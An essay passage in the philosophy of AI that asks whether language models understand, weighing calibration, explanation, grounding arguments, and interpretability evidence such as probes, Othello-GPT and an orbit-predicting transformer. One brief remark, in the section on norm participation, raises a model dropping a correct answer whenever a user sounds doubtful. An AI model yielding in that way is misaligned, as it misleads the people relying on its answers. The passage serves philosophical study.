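The questions that ask for an explanation are the easiest to pass without understanding, because many textbooks contain the answers. The question about drugs A and B is harder to answer from memory because it removes the familiar names. The cough depends on whether a drug blocks the same enzyme as lisinopril. But because losartan acts at a later step than lisinopril, a model could wrongly conclude that later drugs are safe and earlier ones cause a cough. The question about aliskiren catches that mistake. A question about an invented drug would be an even better test, because no textbook mentions it.

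None of these answers went into the doctor's 80%, which came from thousands of questions about which drug to choose. A researcher could also measure calibration on the follow-up questions, but the result would be weak evidence of whether the model can do the reasoning, since a model could be perfectly calibrated by guessing, like the guesser with the five suspects. A high score on those questions would be much better evidence of understanding than good calibration, and the two together would be more useful to the doctor than either alone.

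Wei offers a different way to separate knowing the reason from understanding it. A child may learn from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire and have no idea how wiring could do that. In the earlier logic on which Wei builds, the difference is one of levels:

- An agent knows why φ if, for some t, the agent knows that t explains φ.
- An agent understands why φ if, for some t₁ and t₂, the agent knows that t₂ explains why t₁ explains φ.

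The child has t₁, the wiring, but lacks t₂, which might be that a loose connection gets hot enough to set wood alight. Wei's newer logic extends this to progressively higher standards, so a schoolchild, an undergraduate and an astrophysicist can all understand why the Earth orbits the Sun, some better than others.

This captures what is wrong with the patient who says "because of bradykinin" on his doctor's word. But a patient with a good memory could also learn t₂ by heart. Hills's altered cases guard against this better, because he can't memorize answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, would still say that students who learn an explanation by rote understand a little, because understanding comes in degrees. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, argues that constructing explanations and drawing conclusions take the same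 kind of cognitive ability as ordinary knowledge. If they are right, the model may well have some understanding of the cough, though it would have rather little if it explained bradykinin well and then got aliskiren wrong.

### People who understand more than they can say

Half of Hills's abilities involve stating an explanation, and this part of the view seems too demanding. A violin maker taps a piece of spruce, hears that it is too thick and shaves it in the right place. He may not be able to say what he heard or why shaving it there helped. Yet he adjusts to wood he has never handled, and he knows roughly what would happen if he shaved it somewhere else.

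The chicken-sexer who can't say how he sorts chicks is a weaker counterexample. (Real ones can usually say something about what they look for.) Like the parrot, he has one reliable response, and it gives him no idea what makes a chick male or what else would be different if it were. He doesn't seem to understand the difference he detects. The violin maker is no better at explaining himself, but he does seem to understand wood, because he can cope with altered cases and the chicken-sexer can't.

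Infants and animals raise the same problem for Sellars and Brandom. A baby may pull a cloth to bring a toy within reach when the toy is on the cloth, but not when it is next to the cloth. She seems to understand, in a small way, why pulling works. Brandom would call this sentience, which he contrasts with the sapience of creatures that apply concepts and give reasons. His position is consistent, but the child will be no better at this task when she first learns to say "because", so it is odd to say that her understanding begins then.

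Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, argued in 2009 that even adults can understand why something happens without having an explanation of it. For example, a person who watches a moving model of the solar system can come to see why Mars sometimes appears to travel backward across the sky, but may still be unable to put the reason into words. Another of his examples is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavy things fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true, so the speed of falling can't depend on weight in that way. Lipton thinks that someone who follows this argument understands why bodies accelerate equally, because she sees that they must, even though the argument doesn't mention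 what makes them fall.

Khalifa replies that in every one of Lipton's cases, some correct explanation would give the person all the understanding she has now and more. For example, someone who knows that Earth overtakes Mars on a shorter orbit can say what she saw in the model and work out when it will happen again. He concludes that explanation is the ideal against which we should measure other kinds of understanding. He also points out that a valid argument can leave a person with no understanding. For example, "Either parity is conserved in strong interactions or unicorns exist; unicorns don't exist; so parity is conserved" is sound, but nobody learns any physics from it.

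This is a good defense of the importance of explanations, but it is inconsistent with the strict version of the view, because an explanation can improve the person's understanding only if she already had some.

The strict version is more plausible in science. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, tacit understanding may be enough for a person to predict what an object will do and use it skillfully, but science also requires her to communicate what she understands. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds a similar view, as summarized by the podcast Brain Inspired. He thinks that to claim to understand something in science, a person must be able to produce an explanation of it based on a theory. She also needs the skill to work with the theory, such as the ability to see roughly what it predicts without doing the calculation. Medicine is similar because the doctor has to justify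 the prescription to her patient and her colleagues, so she needs reasons from the model that she wouldn't need from a violin maker.

Language models have roughly the opposite problem to the violin maker's. A model can usually produce a fluent explanation, whether or not the reasons in it played any part in its answer. For people, being able to explain something is usually good evidence of understanding it, because most people can't explain much that they don't understand. Someone who had read enough textbooks and remembered all of them could.

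### Whether a model can be held to what it says

On Brandom's account, a person who gives a reason also becomes answerable for it, so producing the right words is not enough. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models never become answerable in this way. People decide whether a model's output is correct and bear the responsibility for acting on it, and the output counts as a reason only if people treat it as one. In Fenoglio's view, to make a commitment a speaker needs a position in a practice where others can challenge her, penalize her and withdraw her right to make such claims, and where she bears the consequences. No amount of capability would give a model that position. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which models partly succeed in predicting their own behavior or reporting their internal states, and replies that this is only a causal link between a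 state and a report. By the same argument, good calibration would not make a model answerable for its claims.

Fenoglio acknowledges that no behavior could satisfy this criterion, but leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the position it lacks. The criterion is plausible as an account of responsibility but works less well as an account of understanding. Suppose a pharmacologist loses her license, and from then on nobody asks her for reasons or takes her word. She has lost her position in the practice, but she understands the cough as well as she did the day before. Fenoglio could answer that the pharmacologist learned what she knows as a full member of the practice. That is true, but it makes understanding depend on her history, and it isn't clear why the same abilities with a different history should not count as understanding.

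Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, proposes a criterion that a model could partly meet. He distinguishes norm conformance (doing what the standards require) from norm participation, which includes appealing to the standards when someone objects. He thinks that being right very often is not enough without norm participation. If you shout "There is a tiger" and your friend says that it's a leopard, you can point to the stripes, or look again and take it back. People do this constantly, and Schlangen cites one study in which about half of small children's early attempts to say something led to correction or clarification, and another that found an attempt at repair about every 1.4 minutes in ordinary conversation.

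Schlangen argues that even a very accurate system could still need correcting, because people often disagree about what the right answer is. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato is a vegetable, not a fruit, for tax purposes. Such disagreement is also a problem for calibration, which Schlangen doesn't discuss, because calibration compares confidence with an answer key that someone has to settle first. If a model answers "vegetable" with 80% confidence, a tax official and a botanist will score it differently, and the model's calibration can't show which standard is right.

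Schlangen was writing about GPT-3 and image-captioning programs. Current assistants do much better on his test. If the doctor objects that losartan acts on the same pathway as lisinopril, the model can answer that losartan doesn't block the enzyme, or it can withdraw the recommendation. This is at least part of what he meant by participation, provided the model doesn't drop a correct answer whenever someone sounds doubtful. The other part is still missing because, as he points out, a system can't "suffer the consequences" of being wrong. He says the organization that deploys it therefore has to take responsibility for its apparent commitments.

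Some philosophers think that Brandom's ideas fit language models rather well. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that his theory of meaning suits them better than theories on which words mean what they do by representing the world. Brandom explains the meaning of a sentence by its role in inference, and he doesn't start from private intentions, so nobody has to settle whether a model has a mind before applying the theory. Arai and Tsugawa find the normative side of the theory in post-training, where people compare pairs of responses and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred one higher. The penalty for each pair is

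−ln σ(score of preferred response − score of other response)

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. This is log loss again, applied to the event that the rater prefers the first response. If the scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69, and if the preferred response is ahead by 2 points, it falls to 0.13. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

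It is reasonable to call this a way of teaching norms, since people are correcting the model's behavior by their own standards. But the formula includes only which response the rater preferred, so the model gets the correction without the reason for it. In Schlangen's terms, this is training in conformance. Arai and Tsugawa's argument is also mainly about what a model's sentences mean. A sentence about bradykinin could have its full meaning, as it does in a printed textbook, even if nobody had committed themselves to anything by producing it.

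Within a single conversation, the doctor can treat the model much as Brandom thinks people treat one another, by keeping track of what it has claimed, pointing out that two of its claims conflict and asking it to give one up. But admitting a mistake about aliskiren doesn't change the model's weights, so unless someone keeps a record, it may make the same mistake with the next doctor, whereas a colleague who repeated a mistake she had admitted would soon lose credibility.

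A hospital could keep the record itself by logging the model's claims. It could stop using the model for blood pressure drugs after a run of errors, then resume once its answers improved. This is perhaps the kind of institution that Fenoglio allows for, and calibration would be useful there, because a model that gives 95% confidence to a wrong answer should lose more trust than one that gives 55%. But the model still might not be answering for its claims. If the suspension did not change how it reasoned about the next patient, the hospital would only be taking it out of use, as it would a faulty thermometer.

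## The view that statistics of text carry no meaning, however accurate

Deflationists would object to the doctor asking the model for its reasons. They think "losartan" and "80%" mean something to her but not to the model, so the model hasn't made a claim it could understand or defend. On this view, good calibration shows only that certain strings of characters are useful to the people who read them.

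### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. The rules, which identify characters only by shape, tell him which ones to send back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle says he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer running a program has nothing more than he has in the room.

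John Searle's premises are that programs work only on the form of symbols, that minds have thoughts about things, and that working on the form of symbols isn't enough to produce thoughts about things. It follows that running a program isn't enough to produce a mind.

Calibration doesn't change this story. Suppose the rules also tell Searle to write a number after each answer, and the answers he marks "80%" are right 80% of the time. The people outside now know which answers to trust, but Searle doesn't know that he has expressed any doubt.

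One reply is that Searle is only part of a system of man, book and notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would be running a second system whose knowledge he can't access. They are right that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it, but they haven't shown that the system does.

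Others would put the computer in a robot, so that cameras and arms link its symbols to things. Searle replies that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols he can't read. A third suggestion is a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man doing this with water pipes and valves, and denies that the man or the pipes would understand anything. This reply is less convincing, because no single neuron understands Chinese either. Searle thinks brains have causal powers that a simulation lacks, but he doesn't say what they are.

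According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Searle also requires a system to be aware of its understanding. A model whose words were firmly connected to the world could still fail to meet that requirement.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem of how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters. Harnad assumed that such a learner has only symbols and their relations to one another, and that these relations don't connect any symbol to the thing it stands for. He concluded that any meaning must come from people who already know the language. His solution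 was to connect some basic symbols to the senses. A system that could recognize horses and stripes by sight could then learn "zebra" from a description.

A language model represents words as vectors (long lists of numbers) and gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. Its vector for "losartan" is therefore less arbitrary than the shape of a symbol. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this solves the problem, because the vector is still related only to other vectors.

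The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the argument for language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on neighboring islands talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and sends its own replies. Bender and Koller hold that meaning links words to something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate. The octopus receives only the form of the messages, which doesn't include that link, so they conclude that it can't learn what the messages mean however long it listens.

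Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail, and so be found out, if a castaway asked it, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways might never notice. This weakens the original story somewhat, since the failure was supposed to reveal what the octopus lacked. But a deflationist can still hold the premise about form, which doesn't depend on that failure.

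### Titus's argument from word statistics

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, relies less on intuitions about imaginary cases. Her argument has four steps:

1. If a system understands language, the meanings of its internal states help explain what it does.
2. People use words systematically, so the words that occur together are strongly correlated with what those words mean.
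3. A system that responds only to these patterns of occurrence will therefore produce text that looks meaningful.
4. Since this is enough to explain what language models do, it is a better explanation than understanding, because it is simpler.

One of Titus's examples uses a puzzle about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People tend to think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found that simple word-vector programs make the same mistake. Titus thinks they make it because descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", not because they share people's idea of what feminists are like.

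One objection is that behavior is also our only evidence that other people understand anything. Titus replies that we know our own understanding firsthand and that other people have brains like ours, so we have reason to assume that similar behavior in them has a similar cause. She argues that we have no such reason to assume this about a language model.

Her argument extends easily to calibration. Medical texts are usually right about a drug when they agree, and any one answer is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. A model could therefore become roughly calibrated just by responding to how much the texts agree.

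The fourth step is weak. It works for the Linda problem because Titus can identify the pattern of words that produces the mistake, but nobody can identify a similar pattern that would lead a model to the right answer about a newly invented drug. If "statistics" covers whatever a model learns from text, it may, as Sutskever argues, include facts behind the words, such as how drugs work. Titus accepts that experiments on a model's internal states could help settle the question, but she found the evidence available at the time too weak.

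### Reference inherited from other speakers

The claim that a model's words mean nothing is harder to defend if meaning depends on more than what is in the speaker's head. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still use the name to refer to Feynman, though that description fits thousands of people. Someone who wrongly thinks that Einstein invented the atomic bomb is still talking about Einstein. In his account, a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers that goes back to the person who received it.

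Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. If a model counts as part of a linguistic community, its word "losartan" could refer to the drug because the word reached the model through many texts from the people who named the drug.

But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything. Some philosophers answer that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Others think people can pass on a name without any such intention. New names are more of a problem, because when a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, no earlier speaker has used those names for those parts.

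Mandelkern and Linzen give a good reason to think that a model's sentences can be about drugs such as losartan. This matters for calibration because an answer can't be right or wrong about losartan unless it is about losartan. But producing sentences about losartan isn't enough for understanding, since a printed textbook also contains such sentences and doesn't understand them.

### Meaning as conceptual role

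Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. No perpetual motion machine exists, but the phrase is meaningful because of its connections to energy, friction and impossibility. Text contains a lot of evidence about such connections, so a model could learn them without seeing anything. Unlike Brandom, they don't require that anyone hold the model responsible for what it says.

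This works well for words such as "and" and "or", whose logical roles arguably exhaust their meaning, but less well for words that refer to things. The pattern "A blocks B, B clears away C, and C irritates D" fits lisinopril, the enzyme, bradykinin and the airways. It also fits hair, a shower drain, water and the bathroom floor if "damages" replaces "irritates". A larger web of connections would rule out the bathroom example, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that structural matches are easy to find, so a match alone can't determine what a representation is about.

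Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed this theory of meaning, included links to perception and action in a concept's role. A text-only model has no such links in any straightforward sense. The theory also has a problem when applied to people, because if a word's meaning depends on the whole web of concepts, learning one new fact about an enzyme could change the meaning of everything a person says.

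### Meaning acquired in post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière think an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying that information.

They think language models easily meet the first condition. Doctors saw patients cough and wrote about it, and their writing shaped the model's weights. The connection is indirect, but most people's connection to enriched uranium is no more direct, and they can still think about uranium.

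The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. Suppose certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly passes, and sometimes when a pellet does. Their function is to detect flies, because that is how they helped the frog's ancestors survive, so firing at a pellet is an error. If the cells instead represented whatever made them fire, no firing could be an error.

Predicting the next token seems to give a model's internal states only the function of tracking text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument mainly on post-training. In their simplified example, raters prefer whichever answer in a pair is more truthful. Internal states survive this training because they carry information that helps the model give true answers, and this gives them a function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains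 such as board games.

Jumbly Grindrod, another philosopher, finds it odd that such a small final stage of training makes the difference when base models are already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive behavior and meaning are separate, since many simple animals have meaningful internal states.

Suppose that, by coincidence, an untrained model started with exactly the same weights as a trained one. They say its states would represent nothing, because nothing had selected them for any function. Yet it would give the same answers with the same confidence, so it would be equally well calibrated. If they are right, measuring calibration alone cannot show that a model's words have meaning, because a researcher also has to know how the model came to be calibrated.

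The argument, if it works, removes only one reason for denying that models understand language. Its proponents explicitly don't claim that models do understand it.

### What images, tools and action change

These three replies don't require a model to see or act, except in Block's version of conceptual role. Harnad's solution and the robot reply to Searle do require it. Many current models take images, use tools or control robots, so the premise that models have only text is no longer true of them. The dictionary and the octopus are poor comparisons for these models, at least without changes.

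Images alone may not help much. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training the model CLIP to match pictures with captions selected for anything beyond patterns in the pictures and words. Titus similarly holds that image models exploit correlations between images and text. A robot body is not enough either if a separate system controls its movement. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière are more interested in models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, body positions and actions. Training preserves some of its internal states because they help the robot produce a certain result.

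The difference between receiving information and learning from results also matters when a model uses tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. If the doctor's model looks up a patient's potassium level before recommending losartan, which can raise potassium, its answer depends on the state of that patient's blood. But if nobody trains the model on how patients fared, the lookup gives it new information without correcting how it uses that information. Searle would add that the model receives the test result only as symbols, although the doctor also reads it as a number on a screen.

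### Whether calibration connects a model to the world

Log loss compares a model's predictions with text, whereas factual calibration compares its confidence with what is true. Factual calibration might therefore seem to supply the connection to the world that deflationists say is missing.

Suppose one of the castaways asks the octopus every evening whether it will rain the next day. The octopus has never felt rain, but it replies with a percentage based on earlier messages. The castaway keeps a record, and after a few years she finds that it rained on 70% of the days for which the octopus said "70%".

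There is a good case that only the castaway has a connection to the rain. She went outside and looked, while the octopus never learned the results and would have sent the same messages if she had kept no record. She also decided what to count as the octopus's confidence, and with a language model that decision can change the number. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that the usual measures of confidence are all unreliable, partly because users can set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. If a model gives one answer 80% and the only alternative 20% at the normal temperature of 1, doubling the temperature lowers the 80% to about 67% and halving it raises the 80% to about 94%, even though the model's weights stay the same.

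Calibration can also disappear without any change in the model. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, imagines settlers taking an Earth-trained language model to Mars. It still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and its weather forecasts still include rain. If its 30% forecasts of rain were well calibrated on Earth, they would be 30 points too high on Mars, where it never rains. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world, not the world itself.

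Against this view, several years of accurate forecasts need an explanation, and the obvious one is that rain affected what the castaways wrote, which in turn affected the forecasts. The forecasts would have matched the rain even if nobody had checked. A person who had learned about weather only from books might make the same mistakes on her first day on Mars, and nobody would conclude that her beliefs had never been about rain. Cojocariu accepts that a causal chain connects the world to the model, but replies that one also connects a cat to its photograph, and the photograph doesn't refer to the cat.

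The better argument for a connection depends on how the calibration score is used. Measuring calibration after training doesn't change the model. But Finlay and colleagues used such scores as a reward, so whether the answers were true helped determine the model's weights. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this could give some internal states the function of tracking when an answer is right.

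Cojocariu would say that the model still borrows its connection to the world from a human judge, who compares an answer with her own beliefs and passes only a number to the model. This fairly describes much post-training, but a student who takes an exam may also receive only a mark. Cojocariu could answer that the student had coughed, and heard others cough, long before studying pharmacology. The objection is weaker when no person judges the answer, as when a forecast is scored automatically against a rain gauge. Cojocariu would then need the broader claim that only organisms make contact with the world, through encounters that matter to them. That may be true, but it has little to do with whether the model learned from text.

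Even with the rain gauge, the reward depends only on the stated confidence and on whether the answer was right. A medical model could earn it by learning that it usually answers questions about common drugs correctly. Some of its internal states would then track its own reliability, which is a fact about the world, but they wouldn't have to represent anything about bradykinin.

Manufacturers calibrate thermometers too, by adjusting them until their readings match known temperatures. The readings then carry information about temperature, which is their function. A reader of the Brains Blog objected that a thermometer does this "without understanding temperature". Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree, since they argue only for meaning, not understanding. Rewarding a model for calibration may connect it to the world, but that connection is not enough for understanding, since a thermometer has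 one too.

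## The view that understanding is an internal model, with calibration and explanation as its signs

Queloz and Beckmann think that a system understands a subject if it has an internal model of it, whose parts depend on one another roughly as the parts of the subject do, and if this model helps the system predict. They borrow the idea from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that a mental model has a "similar relation-structure" to the thing it represents. A thermometer does not meet this requirement, because although its reading tracks the temperature, nothing inside it corresponds to what warms or cools a room.

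A mechanic who understands engines, for instance, has an internal model in which a faulty thermostat stops coolant from circulating and the engine overheats, so he can work out which repair would help. On this view, he doesn't have to explain this well, since the model can be tacit.

### Why people ask whether someone understands

People often have to choose a doctor or a teacher before they have seen much of that person's work. A track record takes time to collect and mostly covers routine cases, and two people with the same record may perform very differently when something unusual happens. A few good questions can be more useful. A doctor who can say what would happen to a patient on a different drug will probably cope with cases she has never met. Queloz and Beckmann therefore suggest that people developed the concept of understanding as a shortcut for identifying those who will remain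 competent in unfamiliar conditions, which helps them decide whom to trust and learn from.

This is why they reject the view that understanding is simply competence. Understanding is one of several possible sources of competence, and it matters more in a doctor than in a furniture mover. Kepler predicted the planets' motions well because he had grasped the shape of their orbits, whereas Achilles fought well mainly because of his strength, speed and reflexes.

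This is a plausible story about why people care about understanding, but it doesn't establish what understanding is. People could have used the word for reliable advisers regardless of what went on in the advisers' heads. The claim that advisers are reliable because they have an internal model needs its own evidence, especially for language models, which might be reliable for other reasons.

### Brahe, Kepler and Newton in bits

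Queloz and Beckmann measure what a model achieves by the length of a message. To send a set of records D with the help of a model M, the sender first describes the model and then adds whatever it leaves unexplained:

total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to describe the records to someone who already has the model, and it equals the model's total log loss on those records. The model compresses the records if L(M) + L(D | M) is smaller than L(D), the length of the records on their own.

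Brahe measured the planets' positions but couldn't predict their future ones. Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. A few numbers describing the ellipse could then replace pages of Brahe's tables. Newton's laws explained why the orbits have this shape, and they also cover the tides and falling objects.

Suppose there are 10,000 records of planets and 5,000 of tides and falling objects, each 40 bits long. Kepler's laws and Newton's laws each reduce a planetary record to 10 bits, but only Newton's laws do the same for the other records.

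| | Length of the model | Total for the planets alone | Total for all the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahe's tables | none | 400,000 bits | 600,000 bits |
| Kepler's laws | 3,000 bits | 103,000 bits | 303,000 bits |
| Newton's laws | 4,000 bits | 104,000 bits | 154,000 bits |

Kepler's laws give the shortest message for the planets alone. Newton's laws are longer, and the extra length is worthwhile only when the records cover more of the world. (In reality, Newton's laws also predict the planets slightly better, because they allow for the planets' pull on one another.) Queloz and Beckmann accordingly count understanding as deeper when the model is shorter, more accurate and more widely applicable. By this standard, a system given only data on orbits would gain little by going beyond Kepler's laws.

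They also let the importance of brevity vary. The aim is to make

L(future records | M) + λ L(M)

as small as possible, where a larger λ means a stronger preference for short models. The formula refers to future records because a model can fit old ones by memorizing their quirks. People have several reasons to prefer short models: their memories are limited, they have to show quickly that they deserve trust, and they have to teach what they know. Training for accurate prediction doesn't put the same pressure on a neural network. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect such networks to reach what they call opaque understanding, which predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to state or teach. They think many deep learning systems are like this, and large climate models too. A historian's understanding of a period is closer to the opposite, since its patterns are simple enough to teach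 but predict only a little.

A doctor could benefit from a model with opaque understanding of drugs, though she couldn't learn much pharmacology from it. Someone who thinks understanding requires reasons would deny that the model understands at all. The category also creates some difficulty for the formula. Chinchilla's weights are so large that it scores well only if λ is very small or the amount of text is enormous. But if the length of the model hardly counts, a huge table of memorized answers could score well too. Queloz and Beckmann can exclude the table because they also require the model to reflect how the parts of its subject are connected. The formula doesn't measure that, so a low total can't show by itself that a system understands.

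### Signs of an internal model

Nobody can observe another person's internal model directly, so people rely on signs of it. Queloz and Beckmann list five: explaining something by its principles, predicting new cases, solving hard problems, answering what-if questions, and making errors that follow a pattern. A pharmacist who reasons from the enzyme will be wrong mostly about coughs with other causes, such as asthma or a cold, while someone who is guessing could be wrong about any cough.

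Calibration, which isn't on this list, belongs under prediction because L(D | M) grows when a forecaster is overconfident. It is a small part of that sign, since overconfidence added much less to L(D | M) for the reader of detective novels than ignorance did for the guesser.

Calibration is more closely connected to an internal model when errors follow a pattern. If the pharmacist can recognize the cases her model doesn't cover, she can be less confident about them, which gives her resolution as well as calibration. Someone who errs at random can be calibrated but has no resolution. Calibration with high resolution is therefore a better sign of an internal model than calibration alone, though it is still fallible, because a person may learn from experience which questions she gets wrong without knowing why.

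In people these signs usually occur together, because it is hard to explain, predict and answer what-if questions consistently without a model of the subject. So a teacher can infer a lot from one good explanation. The inference is riskier for language models, which can describe one method of adding numbers while using another.

### Grades of understanding

In a neural network, researchers can also look for the internal model itself. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs. They distinguish three grades of understanding, each with its own mechanism.

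Conceptual understanding depends on features. A feature is a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that represents the same thing however it is described. One feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When researchers set this feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

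Understanding the state of the world requires connections between features, such as one from Michael Jordan to basketball. It can also involve tracking a situation as it changes.

Principled understanding goes further, because the network works out its answers from a rule that unifies many facts. The best-known case is a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. At first it memorized its examples and failed on new ones, but after further training it could solve new problems too. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out its method. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so the sums wrap around automatically. It uses several circles because one alone would leave the answer unclear.

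In the cough example, a model with conceptual understanding would treat "lisinopril" and the brand name "Zestril" as the same drug. One that also understood the relevant state of the world would connect lisinopril with coughing. A model with principled understanding would check whether a drug blocks the enzyme to work out whether it is likely to cause the cough. Connecting familiar drugs with their side effects would be enough for good calibration on ordinary exam questions.

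A model's grade of understanding depends on the task, because the same model may compute one answer from a rule and retrieve another from memory. Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that a whole model belongs to one grade.

### How researchers show that a network uses a representation

Finding a representation takes two steps, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with the grammar of singular and plural. Suppose researchers think that a model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They run many sentences through it, record its activations x, and train a simple program called a probe to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. A linear probe computes

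score = w · x + b

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until plural subjects get positive scores and singular subjects get negative ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about grammatical number.

But the model might not use that information, much as a patient's file might contain a test result that the doctor never reads. To check, researchers erase or change the information about grammatical number, leave the rest of the activations alone, and see what the model writes. If it continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", it was relying on that information to choose the verb. Such experiments have damaged verb agreement, as expected.

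The two methods can also explain an error. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and correcting that part of the activations also corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it represented the subject as plural.

Both steps are necessary because probes can mislead. Millière and Buckner describe probes that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. These probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that tends to accompany truth, such as being a simple positive sentence.

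The classic use of both methods was on Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained it on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Each move can flip many of the opponent's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on a square. The network still produced legal moves, even in games with an opening that the researchers had removed from its training data. That opening accounted for a quarter of all possible games.

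Li and colleagues could read the board from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but only with a more complicated, nonlinear probe. This left room for an objection that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. A clever enough program could detect jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation that has no variable for them, and nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. Nanda and colleagues then found that simple linear probes worked almost perfectly when they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Both teams also altered the board in the network's activations, and the network's moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. The jet stream objection is much weaker against this result, because the change in moves shows that the network was using the board in its activations to choose them.

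Researchers showed with Othello-GPT that training on sequences alone can produce an internal model, at least of a small world with fixed rules, but they didn't show how good that model was. Later researchers found that the network tracks the board with a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, and Nanda and colleagues found that it seems to rely on the board less near the end of a game. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that the network plays out future moves to choose between them, which some cognitive scientists would require of a genuine world model.

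### A network that predicts orbits

The progress from Kepler to Newton also inspired a more demanding test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how planets move, then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million weights. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, with the planets' positions given at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

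A physicist who knows Newton's laws can learn to calculate a related quantity from a few examples, because she already thinks in terms of mass, distance and velocity. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with the same internal model should also be able to do this easily. They trained a network a little further on 100 small tasks whose answers depended on these quantities. It often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in very similar states.

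They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One was

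F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which is nonsense as a law of gravity. When they gave another predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

That comparison is not entirely fair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the orbits gave the network little information about the mass, which it needed to predict the force. But even without knowing the mass, a network that had learned Newton's law should have predicted forces that weaken with the square of the distance, and three of the five formulas don't contain the distance.

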